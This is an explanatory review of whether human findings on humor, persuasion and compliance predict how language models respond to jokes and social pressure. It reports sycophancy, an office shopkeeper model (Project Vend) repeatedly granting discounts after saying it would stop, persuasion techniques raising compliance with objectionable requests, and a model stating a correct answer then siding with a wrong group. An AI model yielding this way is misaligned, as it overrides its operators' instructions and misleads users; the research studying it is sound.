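# What research on humor, persuasion and compliance predicts about language models

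## Humor, persuasion and susceptibility: the ideas needed

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether humor makes people easier to influence. They have compared funny messages with serious ones, put people in a good mood before showing them an argument, and joked with people before asking them for favors. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learned from text that people wrote, and people now argue with them, joke with them and ask them for things. Some of the human findings may also hold for models. Transfer means that an effect first found in people also appears in a model.

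There is little direct evidence on how humor affects language models, because almost nobody has compared prompts that differ only by a joke. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that most research on models and persuasion is about models persuading, and less is about models being persuaded. Claims about what jokes do to a model are therefore usually inferred from studies of people or from studies of other kinds of influence on models.

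### A joke and a discount

Suppose a shop has an AI assistant on its website, and the owner has told it to give no discounts. A customer opens with a joke about the price of socks, and the assistant plays along. A few messages later, the customer asks for ten percent off, and the assistant agrees.

The customer may have persuaded the assistant, meaning that a message changed what it believes or favors. If someone asked it separately, it would then call this discount fair. But the assistant may also have given the discount without changing its stated position. This would be compliance, which means doing what another party asks, whether or not any belief changes. Someone can lend a colleague twenty dollars, for example, without forming a new opinion about lending. An experimenter has to ask for an opinion to detect persuasion, and check whether the request was granted to detect compliance.

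Everyday speech also mixes up humor, amusement and mood. Humor is a property of a message that someone means to be funny or finds funny, such as the joke about the socks. Amusement is the listener's short-lived emotion of finding something funny. Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, describe it as the emotion of social or mental play, with a "not serious" quality and a low sense of responsibility. Mood is a milder, longer-lasting feeling that is not about any one thing. A customer who has had a pleasant morning can be in a good mood without hearing a joke.

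A play frame is a shared understanding that people do not seriously mean what they are saying or doing right now. Suppose a customer and an assistant have spent ten messages pretending that the shop is a pirate ship. If the customer then asks for "a tenth of the booty", the request falls within the play frame, so it isn't obvious that the customer wants a real discount. The assistant might respond with message discounting, which means setting a message aside as only a joke when forming a judgment. The humor would then make the assistant less likely to give the discount.

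These distinctions matter more for a model than for a person. The joke and the signs of a play frame are in the text, but the model may or may not have an internal state that corresponds to amusement. Researchers can look for an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept and that they can strengthen or weaken. Finding one does not settle whether the model feels anything. A mood that lasts from one conversation to the next is even harder to picture, because a model starts each conversation afresh unless someone gives it a memory.

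A real shop has come close to the sock case. For Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were employees who wrote to it over the chat service Slack, and they were not solemn about it. One light-hearted request for a tungsten cube set off a run of orders for what the model later called "specialty metal items". Employees talked the shopkeeper into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one of them questioned a staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model replied that this was an excellent point. It announced a plan to drop discount codes, and within days it was offering them again. The stated position moved at once and the behavior barely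 moved, which is why a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other. (Forgetting may explain part of the relapse, since Anthropic lists memory among the shopkeeper's troubles.)

### Two routes to a judgment

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many conflicting results. An expert speaker, for instance, raised agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain these conflicts by proposing that people reach a judgment by one of two routes.

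A person on the central route weighs the arguments by recalling what they know about the topic, checking the claims against it and forming a view of the merits. A person on the peripheral route relies on a simpler cue, such as the speaker's likability or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to the material. The other, who hasn't studied, thinks about the pattern of answers instead of the subject and picks "b" because the last two answers were "c".

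These routes are the two ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them, and less able when they are distracted or know little about the topic. As either motivation or ability falls, arguments influence the person less and cues influence them more. Petty and Cacioppo also expected opinions formed on the central route to last longer, resist later attack better and predict behavior more reliably.

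A joke could play several roles in this scheme. It could serve as a cue by making the speaker likable. It could change how much the listener thinks, by distracting them or making the issue seem unimportant. It could also make the listener's thoughts more favorable. Occasionally the joke is itself an argument, such as when the listener is deciding whether to hire the speaker as a comedian. The theory allows all of these roles but does not, on its own, predict which will dominate, so "humor persuades through the peripheral route" is a hypothesis that needs evidence in each case.

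The social psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a closely related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is careful thought about the information. Heuristic processing applies a learned rule of thumb, such as "experts know best", to something easy to notice. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain the choice between them with two principles. People prefer less effort to more, but they also want a certain level of confidence in a judgment, and they keep thinking, if they can, until they reach it. Knowing what the previous customer chose gives most people enough confidence to pick a sandwich, but usually not a mortgage. On this account, amusement could cut thinking short by lowering the confidence a person wants or by raising the confidence they already have.

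The two theories differ somewhat on whether the routes compete. Petty and Cacioppo propose a trade-off in which cues matter less as people scrutinize the message more. Chaiken and Ledgerwood stress that both kinds of processing can happen at once. The effects of a likable speaker and a good argument may then add together, or careful thought may weaken the cue's effect.

Likability is the cue closest to humor, and Chaiken (1980) tested it in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Students read an interview in which a university administrator first praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular position, such as switching the university to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss that topic at a later session responded to the number of arguments, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Those who expected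 to discuss a different topic responded to his likability, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. On a 15-point scale, they moved 2.59 points toward the likable speaker's position but only 1.18 toward the unlikable one's. About ten days later, the shift toward the likable speaker's position had shrunk to 1.65 points.

Despite this pattern, Chaiken could not show in that experiment that the stakes significantly changed the effect of either factor. A second experiment, with 80 students, compared a likable speaker giving one argument with an unlikable speaker giving five, and the interaction with the stakes was significant. When the issue was remote, the likable speaker changed opinions more, by 4.68 points to 2.18. When it was personally relevant, the unlikable speaker changed them more, by 3.73 points to 2.78, though that difference was not significant by itself.

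Counting arguments is also a problem, because people can use the number as a rule of thumb ("There are a lot of reasons here, so it must be right"), and Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it among the cues. Varying the quality of the arguments is a cleaner test. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) did this in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using a magazine advertisement that contained strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser mattered more to those who were not.

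### The argument-strength test

The argument-strength test has become the standard way to measure scrutiny, meaning how far a judgment depends on the quality of the arguments given. The experimenter gives some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same proposal, then compares how much the two groups agree with it. A larger gap indicates more scrutiny, because people who are paying attention should find the strong arguments much more convincing.

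Griskevicius and colleagues used a well-known version, in which students read nine arguments for a compulsory final exam at their university. The strong and weak versions of an argument both look like evidence at a glance. One strong argument was that starting salaries at one university had risen by over $6,000 in the two years in which it introduced such exams, compared with $850 at similar universities without them. Its weak counterpart was that a faculty member's son had surveyed his friends and most of them liked the idea, and that the exams would continue a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle.

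Now suppose half the readers have just heard something funny. The ratings below are invented, and higher numbers mean more agreement with the proposal.

| Invented ratings | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral readers | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Amused readers | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The gap in agreement between good and bad cases falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Amused readers hardly distinguish the two, as we would expect if they scrutinize arguments less. Average agreement rises by only half a point, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would report that amusement makes people slightly more agreeable and would miss the larger change in the gap.

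The choice of arguments matters just as much. Amusement appears to increase persuasion by 1.5 points with only the weak set, and to reduce it by half a point with only the strong set. Both results would be correct, though they would seem to contradict each other.

In a different invented outcome, amused readers give 6.5 to the strong arguments and 4.0 to the weak ones. The average is again 5.25, but the gap is still 2.5. These readers weigh the arguments as carefully as before and add half a point of goodwill to both. The average alone can't distinguish goodwill from inattention. Pooled results can have the same limit. Researchers who combine experiments often convert each one into an effect size r, a correlation from -1 to 1 that puts results from different studies on one scale. An r for agreement would reflect the same half-point rise in both cases.

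When people rate strong and weak arguments almost equally, the ratings don't show whether they didn't care or couldn't tell the difference. Experimenters therefore often collect people's thoughts as well. Chaiken gave her students three minutes to write down their reactions to the interview. Negative thoughts about the message in such a list are a sign of counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Experiments of this kind suggest that amusement makes weak arguments more acceptable to people, as Griskevicius and colleagues found.

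### Susceptibility in a language model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what text comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including an argument or a comedy sketch, but it is not yet an assistant. Further training, called post-training, gives the model its assistant character and its refusals, which are cases where it declines a request that its developers trained it not to fulfil.

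Pretraining and post-training could each leave a model open to social influence. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, point out that human text is full of people who defer to experts and return favors, so a model that learns to predict the text may also learn those responses. In post-training, human raters then reward answers that feel polite and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible account but say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. If they are right, the same could be true of banter. In human conversation, a shared joke often comes before an easygoing reply, and a model could learn that pattern without being amused. The extension to banter is an inference, and post-training could also have the opposite effect, since it teaches models to keep refusing certain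 requests.

Being moved by a message is not a fault in itself. Suttle and Lillis had 20 model set-ups judge 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments for each side. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge, whereas every advocate would have won half the time if arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be open to good arguments without letting the more skilful advocate decide the case. They also warn that a model that seems unmoved may be exercising independent judgment or may simply be unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones. In the second case, it resembles the amused readers in the table.

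Susceptibility is narrower than persuadability. It is how much a cue that should not matter changes a model's answer, compared with a matched control, which is a prompt of similar length, tone and content that lacks only that cue. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers tried to change models' stances on a controversial claim and checked whether the change survived eight unrelated exchanges. With GPT and Mistral models, persuasion tactics produced more lasting changes than a conversation with no tactic. The Llama model changed its stance most often when the researchers used no tactic. Without the no-tactic conversations, they would have credited their tactics with changes that happened anyway.

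A model can be susceptible in what it accepts as true, mistaking a weak argument for a strong one or coming to assert something false. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models under sustained persuasive pressure asserted that the Earth is flat. For humor, the question is whether a model finds a bad argument more convincing when it comes with a joke.

A model can also grant a request it would otherwise refuse. Meincke and colleagues found that classic persuasion techniques raised compliance with such requests from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations with three models. The sock customer's request is another example, although the rule against discounts came from the shop owner's instructions rather than from training. A model may not follow such rules strictly. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that discounts at the office shop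 fell by about 80% after Anthropic introduced newer models and an AI manager. Staff who tried to exploit the shopkeeper still succeeded, and Anthropic compared its business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Nobody tried the same requests without the banter, so we can't estimate from the shop how much the joking contributed.

Finally, a model can soften a judgment, giving a kinder assessment than the work deserves when a user asks for one. This overlaps with sycophancy, in which a model shifts its stated judgment toward what pleases the user. Suppose someone submits a clumsy poem with a joke about their own lack of talent, asks for a score out of ten, and the model gives it a seven. That would be susceptibility to humor only if the same poem would have scored lower with an equally friendly remark that contained no joke.

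## How much humor changes people's minds

How large an effect we should look for in a language model depends partly on how large the effect is in people. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 89 studies of humor and persuasion from several fields. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving the larger ones more weight.

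The average effect of humor on persuasion was r = .13, which Walter and colleagues call weak but statistically significant. Humor had its largest effect on knowledge, or what people learned from the message, at r = .23. The effect was .12 on attitudes and .09 on behavioral intent, or what people say they plan to do.

These outcomes measure persuasion rather than compliance. Someone who says they might buy the socks has not bought them, and such experiments don't necessarily involve a request. The figure of .13 is therefore little help in predicting whether a joke gets a customer a discount.

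Walter and colleagues' results did not support a sleeper effect for humor, in which a humorous message becomes more persuasive over time. Some researchers had expected one because a listener might dismiss a claim that came in a joke, then forget the joke and remember the claim. There is therefore no established human pattern of this kind to look for in a model that keeps a memory between conversations.

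### What a correlation of .13 looks like

Suppose 1,000 people read a funny message, another 1,000 read a serious one, and half of all 2,000 end up agreeing. With r = .13, about 565 readers of the funny message and 435 readers of the serious one would agree, compared with about 500 in each group if humor made no difference. These figures come from adding half of r, or 6.5 percentage points, to 50% for the funny message and subtracting it for the serious one.

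| Outcome in Walter and colleagues | r | Funny message | Serious message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Knowledge | .23 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 56% | 44% |
| Behavioral intent | .09 | 54.5% | 45.5% |

These percentages are illustrative, and the figure of 565 persuaded people is not an actual count. The conversion assumes that the groups are the same size, that everyone either agrees or doesn't, and that half agree overall.

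Most persuasion experiments use rating scales instead. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an r of .13 means the two averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.4 points. About 55% of the funny-message group would be in the upper half of all the ratings, compared with 45% of the other group, a gap of about 10 percentage points rather than 13. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read the funny message would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

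The gap also shrinks when agreement is rare. If only 10% of people agree after the serious message, r = .13 corresponds to about 19% agreeing after the funny one, which is nearly double but only nine points higher. We therefore can't assume that humor will add 13 percentage points in a new setting, especially one where requests are almost always refused.

### A small average and a wide spread

An average of .13 could come from jokes that nearly all help a little, or from jokes that help a lot in some experiments and backfire in others. To see how consistent such effects are, O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalyzed data from 30 meta-analyses, including the one by Walter and colleagues, in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021). The average for humor was r = .119, across 58 comparisons with 10,398 participants.

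Their 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for that average, runs from .060 to .178. It excludes zero, so humor probably does help a little on average. Their 95% prediction interval, the range of effects we could expect in new comparisons like the old ones, runs from -.30 to .50. At the bottom of that range, 35% of people would agree after the funny message and 65% after the serious one. At the top, the figures would be 75% and 25%. If the effects follow a bell curve, the serious message should do better in nearly three out of ten comparisons.

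Humor is typical in this respect. Across 30 choices a writer might make, such as telling a story or citing statistics, the median effect was about .10, and humor ranked twelfth. Even using strong arguments instead of weak ones had an average effect of only .190. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included effects in both directions.

O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that r measures the difference between two messages, so a small r does not mean that the messages failed. A funny leaflet and a serious one could both persuade most of their readers to get a flu vaccine even if the r for humor were close to zero.

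The true average may be smaller than .12. O'Keefe and Hoeken used the results as the original meta-analysts recorded them, without correcting for missing studies. They warn that if experiments with small effects are less likely to be available, the averages will be too high. An analysis of differences between advertising studies found some bias in the academic results on humor.

Small experiments make this problem worse. According to O'Keefe and Hoeken, a researcher needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = .10, but the median study in their collection had 161. The humor comparisons averaged about 179 people each. An experiment of that size would detect a true effect of .12 only about a third of the time, and when it did, it would usually overestimate the effect. I therefore suspect that .13 is too high.

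### Advertisements and satire

A 2009 meta-analysis combined 369 correlations from decades of advertising research on humor. Humor draws attention to an advertisement, makes people feel better and makes them like the advertisement more. It also increases their intention to buy and improves their attitude to the brand, but its effect on attitude to the brand is about half its effect on liking for the advertisement.

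Humor in advertising also makes the source less credible. There is no evidence that it makes people like the advertiser more, or that it changes their positive or negative thoughts. The lack of change in negative thoughts counts against the idea that jokes work by keeping people from thinking of objections, since fewer objections should mean fewer negative thoughts.

The evidence on satire is less favorable to humor. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), which covers 70 effects and 22,969 participants, compares satirical news with regular news on similar subjects, and separately with messages that contained no relevant information. Satire made people feel better than regular news did, but it also made them more inclined to discount the message as only a joke. Evidence that satire persuaded people overall was limited.

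How much people seemed to learn from satire depended heavily on the comparison. They learned more from satire than from messages with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news. The first result mostly shows that people learn from messages that contain relevant information. Walter and colleagues' figure of .23 for knowledge may also depend on what the comparison group read.

Satire also persuaded Republicans more than other voters, and students more than the general population. It was more persuasive on television than online or in print, and more persuasive when it targeted social actors. The result for students is a reason for caution about the wider literature, because psychologists often test their own students.

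*From Punchlines to Punches* (2023) combines 33 studies of political satire, with 7,469 participants in total. It distinguishes light-hearted (Horatian) satire from the more biting (Juvenalian) kind, and finds no overall persuasive advantage for satire.

An overall effect near zero can result from real effects that cancel out. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (2024) reports six experiments, with 3,139 participants, that measured how people responded to funny and unfunny messages and how those responses related to their attitudes. Some responses moved attitudes toward the message and others moved them away, leaving little overall change. In earlier work the paper cites, people who found satire funnier sometimes had more favorable attitudes and sometimes less favorable ones.

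### Which jokes work, and on whom

Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rises as humor gets stronger, reaches a peak and then falls. In advertising, though, attitudes toward the brand rise linearly with how funny people find the advertisement.

Both results could be right. A sock advertisement rarely asks people to give up an opinion, so it may not matter much if they remember only that it was very funny. People who hear a very funny speech about pensions, though, might remember the jokes and none of the argument. This explanation is a guess. The inverted U is also uncertain, because meta-analysts usually have to compare mild jokes from some experiments with strong jokes from others, and those experiments differ in topic, medium and audience.

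Jokes related to the message seem to work better than unrelated ones. Griskevicius and colleagues, for example, used a proposal that a university adopt a compulsory final exam. A joke about a graduate who can't remember his major is related to that proposal, while a joke about a penguin in a bar is not. Walter and colleagues found that related humor was more effective for highly involved people, who have a stake in the topic or care about it. Greijdanus and van der Voorn (2022), in *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report from the same meta-analysis that related humor tended to persuade people with high and low involvement, while unrelated humor seemed to work only on those with low involvement.

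This fits Petty and Cacioppo's two routes to persuasion fairly well. The joke about the forgetful graduate contains a small argument for the exam, so someone weighing the proposal can use it. The penguin can only make the speaker more likable or distract the audience, and neither should sway careful listeners much.

Greijdanus and van der Voorn, citing Walter and colleagues, report that humor also has weaker effects on health topics. They suggest that people think longer about their health than about ordinary purchases. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), a systematic review of 62 experiments in 48 articles, did find effects on attitudes and behavioral outcomes. Humor seemed particularly useful for audiences who lacked the motivation or ability to process health messages. But the review advises caution when the audience is young people or parents, or when the condition is severe,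 high-risk or affects vulnerable groups. The results also depended on the strength of the arguments and people's resistance to pressure.

There is less evidence that humor changes what people do. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, another systematic review, found only two studies that reported direct behavioral outcomes. One found a greater intention to look for health information and the other found more willingness to buy healthy food, but neither result shows a change in behavior itself.

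The audience's existing opinions also matter. Nicholas Carcioppolo, a communication researcher at the University of Miami, and four graduate students tested this in *When Humor Appeals Fail and When They Succeed* (2025). They grouped people by whether they favored the recommended behavior and whether that attitude came from their values, then showed them social media posts with mocking humor, friendly humor or no humor. Gutierrez (2026) describes the posts, which were for an invented coffee brand, in *Understanding the many uses of humor*. The mocking one read "There is no such thing as strong coffee. Just Weak People." The friendly one joked about hating everyone before and after coffee, and the serious one read "Rise and Grind".

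People whose values opposed the behavior found the posts least funny, and people whose values supported it found them funniest. Mocking humor worked especially poorly on opponents, who could take it as a personal attack. Carcioppolo thinks people are most open to persuasion when their attitudes are weaker and unconnected to their values.

Participants who saw more humor in a post also had more favorable attitudes and stronger intentions. But people who already agreed with a post tended to find it funnier, so at least part of the link may be due to agreement making posts seem funnier rather than humor persuading people.

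In their own experiment, Greijdanus and van der Voorn showed cartoons from a campaign against binge drinking to 127 participants in the Netherlands, all of whom identified as women who have sex with women. Cartoons with a female couple amused participants more and angered them less than cartoons with a male-female couple. But the brief health message did not change how risky participants thought binge drinking was, how they felt about it or how much they intended to do it. With only 127 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

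Details like these may not make the effect of a joke much more predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked separately at particular audiences and types of message for the 15 of their 30 message choices, including humor, that had enough results. Choosing the most favorable condition raised the average r by a median of only .06, and 97% of the prediction intervals for single conditions still included effects in both directions. Some conditions also had little data, with only ten results for satire shown to people with low involvement. O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet.

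### What the experiments compared

Part of the spread may come from how researchers create humor. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, examined 47 articles on experiments outside advertising. In 26 of them (55%), researchers compared something funny with something serious or unfunny. In six, they varied a humor technique or compared types of humor without a serious control. In another six, they varied a cue around the humor, such as a laugh track or the company of other viewers.

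Suppose one group watches a comedian talk about recycling and another watches a newsreader do the same. The comedian may also be more surprising, informal and familiar, so if the first group recycles more, the jokes are only one possible reason. Comparing a single program with and without its jokes only partly solves this problem. Miczo and Zhao point out that viewers expect a sitcom to be funny, so those who see a version without jokes may be reacting to the disappointment.

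Using only one message of each type is also a problem. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare it to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. A meta-analysis helps because it averages over many jokes, so some of their peculiarities should cancel out. But it can't remove a difference that recurs across studies. If the funny message is usually also the more surprising one, some of the .13 may be due to surprise.

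Researchers also measure the response to humor rather loosely. Miczo and Zhao separate recognizing that something is a joke, understanding it, enjoying it and agreeing with its point. An accountant might enjoy a joke about crooked accountants and still think accountants are honest. A rating from "not humorous" to "humorous" could reflect recognition or enjoyment. Researchers used a general measure of perceived humor in 35 of the 47 articles, and measured agreement with the joke's content in only three. In eight, they didn't measure the response to the humor at all.

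Miczo and Zhao cite an earlier meta-analysis of 80 studies in which material meant to be funny made people see much more humor on average, though the size of the effect varied widely. A weak result, such as the average of .13, might therefore mean that humor does not persuade or that the jokes were not very funny. Only 17 of the 47 articles used people's responses to the humor to help explain its effects or when they occurred. About half used them only to check that the funny version seemed funny.

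### What to expect from a language model

The average human effect, r = .13, would be small if it transferred to models. A model that accepts a weak argument in half of all trials, some with a joke and some without, would accept it in about 56.5% of trials with the joke and 43.5% without. For comparison, the rise in compliance that Meincke and colleagues found with other persuasion techniques is equivalent to about r = .16.

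A researcher would need about 230 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 56.5% and 43.5%. Running that many trials is easy with a model, but repeating the same joke, even 100,000 times, only gives a more precise estimate for that joke. The human results vary so much between messages that a researcher would need many jokes, each with its own matched control, spread over several topics. O'Keefe and Hoeken recommend the same approach for experiments on people.

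Experiments should also vary the recipient, because different models may respond differently, and so may the same model with different instructions from its owner. The closest equivalent to Carcioppolo's audience groups would come from asking a model for its position before it sees any message, then testing jokes on claims it accepts, rejects or is unsure about. A joke might help persuade a model of a claim it is unsure about but have no effect on one it firmly rejects.

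It would also help to measure several outcomes separately, because a model might rate a funny sales pitch as better written without rating the product more highly, much as people like a funny advertisement more than the brand behind it. The gain in knowledge that people get from humor seems less likely to appear in models, because part of it may come from humor holding people's attention, and a model receives the whole message whether or not it is entertaining.

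Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for any particular joke. If one joke made one model less agreeable, that result would be well within the range that O'Keefe and Hoeken found in people.

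## When a human finding predicts what a model will do

The average effect of humor in people is a forecast for language models only if findings about people carry over to models at all. Nobody has settled this for jokes, so the case for transfer depends on an argument about how developers build models. It has four premises:

1. Human text records a pattern in which a social cue, such as a joke, comes before a certain kind of response, such as a favor.
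2. A model that learns to predict the text learns the pattern.
3. The assistant character acts on the pattern, and doesn't merely describe it when asked.
4. Post-training and step-by-step reasoning leave the pattern in place.

If novels, forum posts and chat logs contain many shopkeepers who laugh at a customer's joke and then lower the price, a model trained on them will learn that a discount is likely to follow a joke. The assistant in the sock shop would then give a discount when a customer jokes, despite its training to follow the owner's rules and even after a minute of reasoning.

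The argument works only if all four premises are true. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

### What text contains and what models learn from it

Meincke and colleagues list several patterns that recur in writing, including people keeping their commitments and people being more lenient with their own group than with strangers. People granting favors in response to jokes probably belongs on the list, but writing also contains many customs officers, referees and bank clerks who aren't won over by jokes.

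Text is a skewed record of behavior, too. A customer who jokes and gets free socks is more likely to post about it than one who jokes and pays full price. Published research is skewed in a similar way. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the median effect fell from r = .25 in the original studies to .10 when researchers repeated them. Some of that fall is unsurprising, because the project repeated only positive results. But the journals and textbooks a model learns from probably contain more of the larger numbers, so the model may exaggerate how strongly people respond. This is a bigger problem for predicting an effect's size than its direction.

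Models learn a great deal about how people respond. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model assigned to what each person did. In the Qwen family, base models, which have learned only to predict text, got better at this from one generation to the next. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, described 30 experiments based on classic human studies to eight models and asked them to predict the direction of each result. On a scale from -1 (every direction wrong) to 1 (every direction right), the best model scored 0.847.

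However, a model can answer such questions by remembering a famous experiment, without having learned a pattern it would apply elsewhere. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate the two using the Asch conformity experiment. In that experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose told the model Llama 3.3 70B that it was in a replication of the experiment and gave it a warm, cooperative character that valued harmony. The model went along with the wrong answer in 46.2% of the critical trials. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, the figure fell to 3.8%, as would be expected if the model was recalling the version with lines. In another model, gpt-oss-120B, the same change lowered the figure only from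 96.7% to 85.8%, so that model had apparently learned something more general.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) also found that models' answers diverged from people's when they changed a few words in a way that greatly changed the meaning. This happened even with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments. A researcher who reuses the jokes and arguments from a well-known humor study may therefore learn what the model has memorized about the study, but little about how it responds to a new joke.

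### Knowing a pattern and acting on it

A model can predict that people become more agreeable after a joke without its assistant character doing the same, just as a novelist can write a gullible shopkeeper without being gullible.

Zheng and colleagues measured this gap by running their 30 experiments with models as the participants. The models acted in groups, usually over several rounds, and could see only what a participant would see. The best model's score fell from 0.847 for predicting the results to 0.453 for reproducing them, and all eight models did worse at reproducing. Giving the best model its own predictions raised its score only to 0.520, which was not a statistically significant increase. Rewording the instruction that assigned the role changed scores more. They ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across wordings that meant roughly the same thing.

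The six experiments from social psychology were an exception, with average scores across the models of 0.521 for prediction and 0.508 for reproduction. The small gap is mildly encouraging for humor, which belongs to the same field, but it is partly due to the models' predictions being worse there than in any other field. Zheng and colleagues also found that models did worse when more steps lay between the change in the situation and the outcome, and a joke followed directly by a request involves few steps.

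Bose's experiment shows that a model's conformity can depend heavily on the character and situation the prompt sets up. When the prompt did not name the experiment and gave the model no personality, all three models went along with the group in less than 1% of trials. Naming the experiment raised the rate to 83.3% in gpt-oss-120B but had almost no effect on the two Llama models. In its answers, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct line and then sided with the group.

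The sock shop owner's instructions may therefore matter as much as the customer's joke. An owner who asks for a warm, easygoing assistant may also get one that responds differently to banter. Nobody has measured this for humor, but Bose found that a single sentence about personality could remove, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

Developers also train assistants on what people prefer to receive, which can differ from how people behave. Customers may want a shop assistant with endless patience, though few human shop assistants have it. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training models on people's preferences is not enough to make them act more like people, and sometimes makes them act less like people. Training on actual human responses did make the models' answers harder to tell from people's.

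### What post-training and reasoning change

There is good evidence that some patterns survive post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models with different biases and trained each on the other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining.

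Post-training still changed how those biases appeared. One measure was belief bias, the tendency to let existing beliefs distort judgments of whether an argument is valid. On a scale from -1 to 1, the two models scored near zero before their original instruction training. Afterward, one scored 0.50 and the other -0.32. These models were small by current standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that post-training simply strengthens or weakens a human tendency.

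Binz and colleagues provide the main evidence against the premise. Post-training made models worse at predicting human responses in every model family they tested. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. In the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If that trend continues, findings about humans will become a worse guide to new assistants even as their base models become more human-like.

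Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether post-training makes models worse at predicting human decisions depends on the situation. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on games. In games with several rounds of bargaining, negotiation or persuasion, where people respond to how the other player has treated them, the base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as the base models. A customer who banters for ten messages before asking for a discount is closer to the games with several rounds, where post-training made predictions worse.

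However, these results are about how well models predict people, and a model can become less human-like by becoming more susceptible to influence. For example, post-training that rewards politeness might make an assistant yield to jokes that wouldn't sway a human shopkeeper.

The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier models made on classic tests of bias. But the training data for those models almost certainly included the classic tests. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from the same four families and found no family in which the reasoning model was less biased. Bias also did not reliably decline in any model as it reasoned for longer.

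Reasoning may change which cues work. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preference by an average of 65% on a triage task, but by only 5% to 26% on a test of social bias. It more than tripled the effect of worked examples on both. The models' written reasoning may explain the difference, since it discounted social pressure on principle but treated examples as evidence about what the task required.

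A single joke looks more like social pressure, which reasoning might weaken, while a long run of banter in which the assistant has already given away a pair of socks looks more like a set of examples. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) argues that in AI agents that operate computer interfaces, reasoning may change how outside influence reaches the agent without blocking it.

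### Repeating psychology experiments on models

Another way to judge transfer is to repeat many human experiments on models and count how often the results match. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) did this in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. A main effect is the difference that one factor makes by itself, such as more agreement after a funny message than after a serious one.

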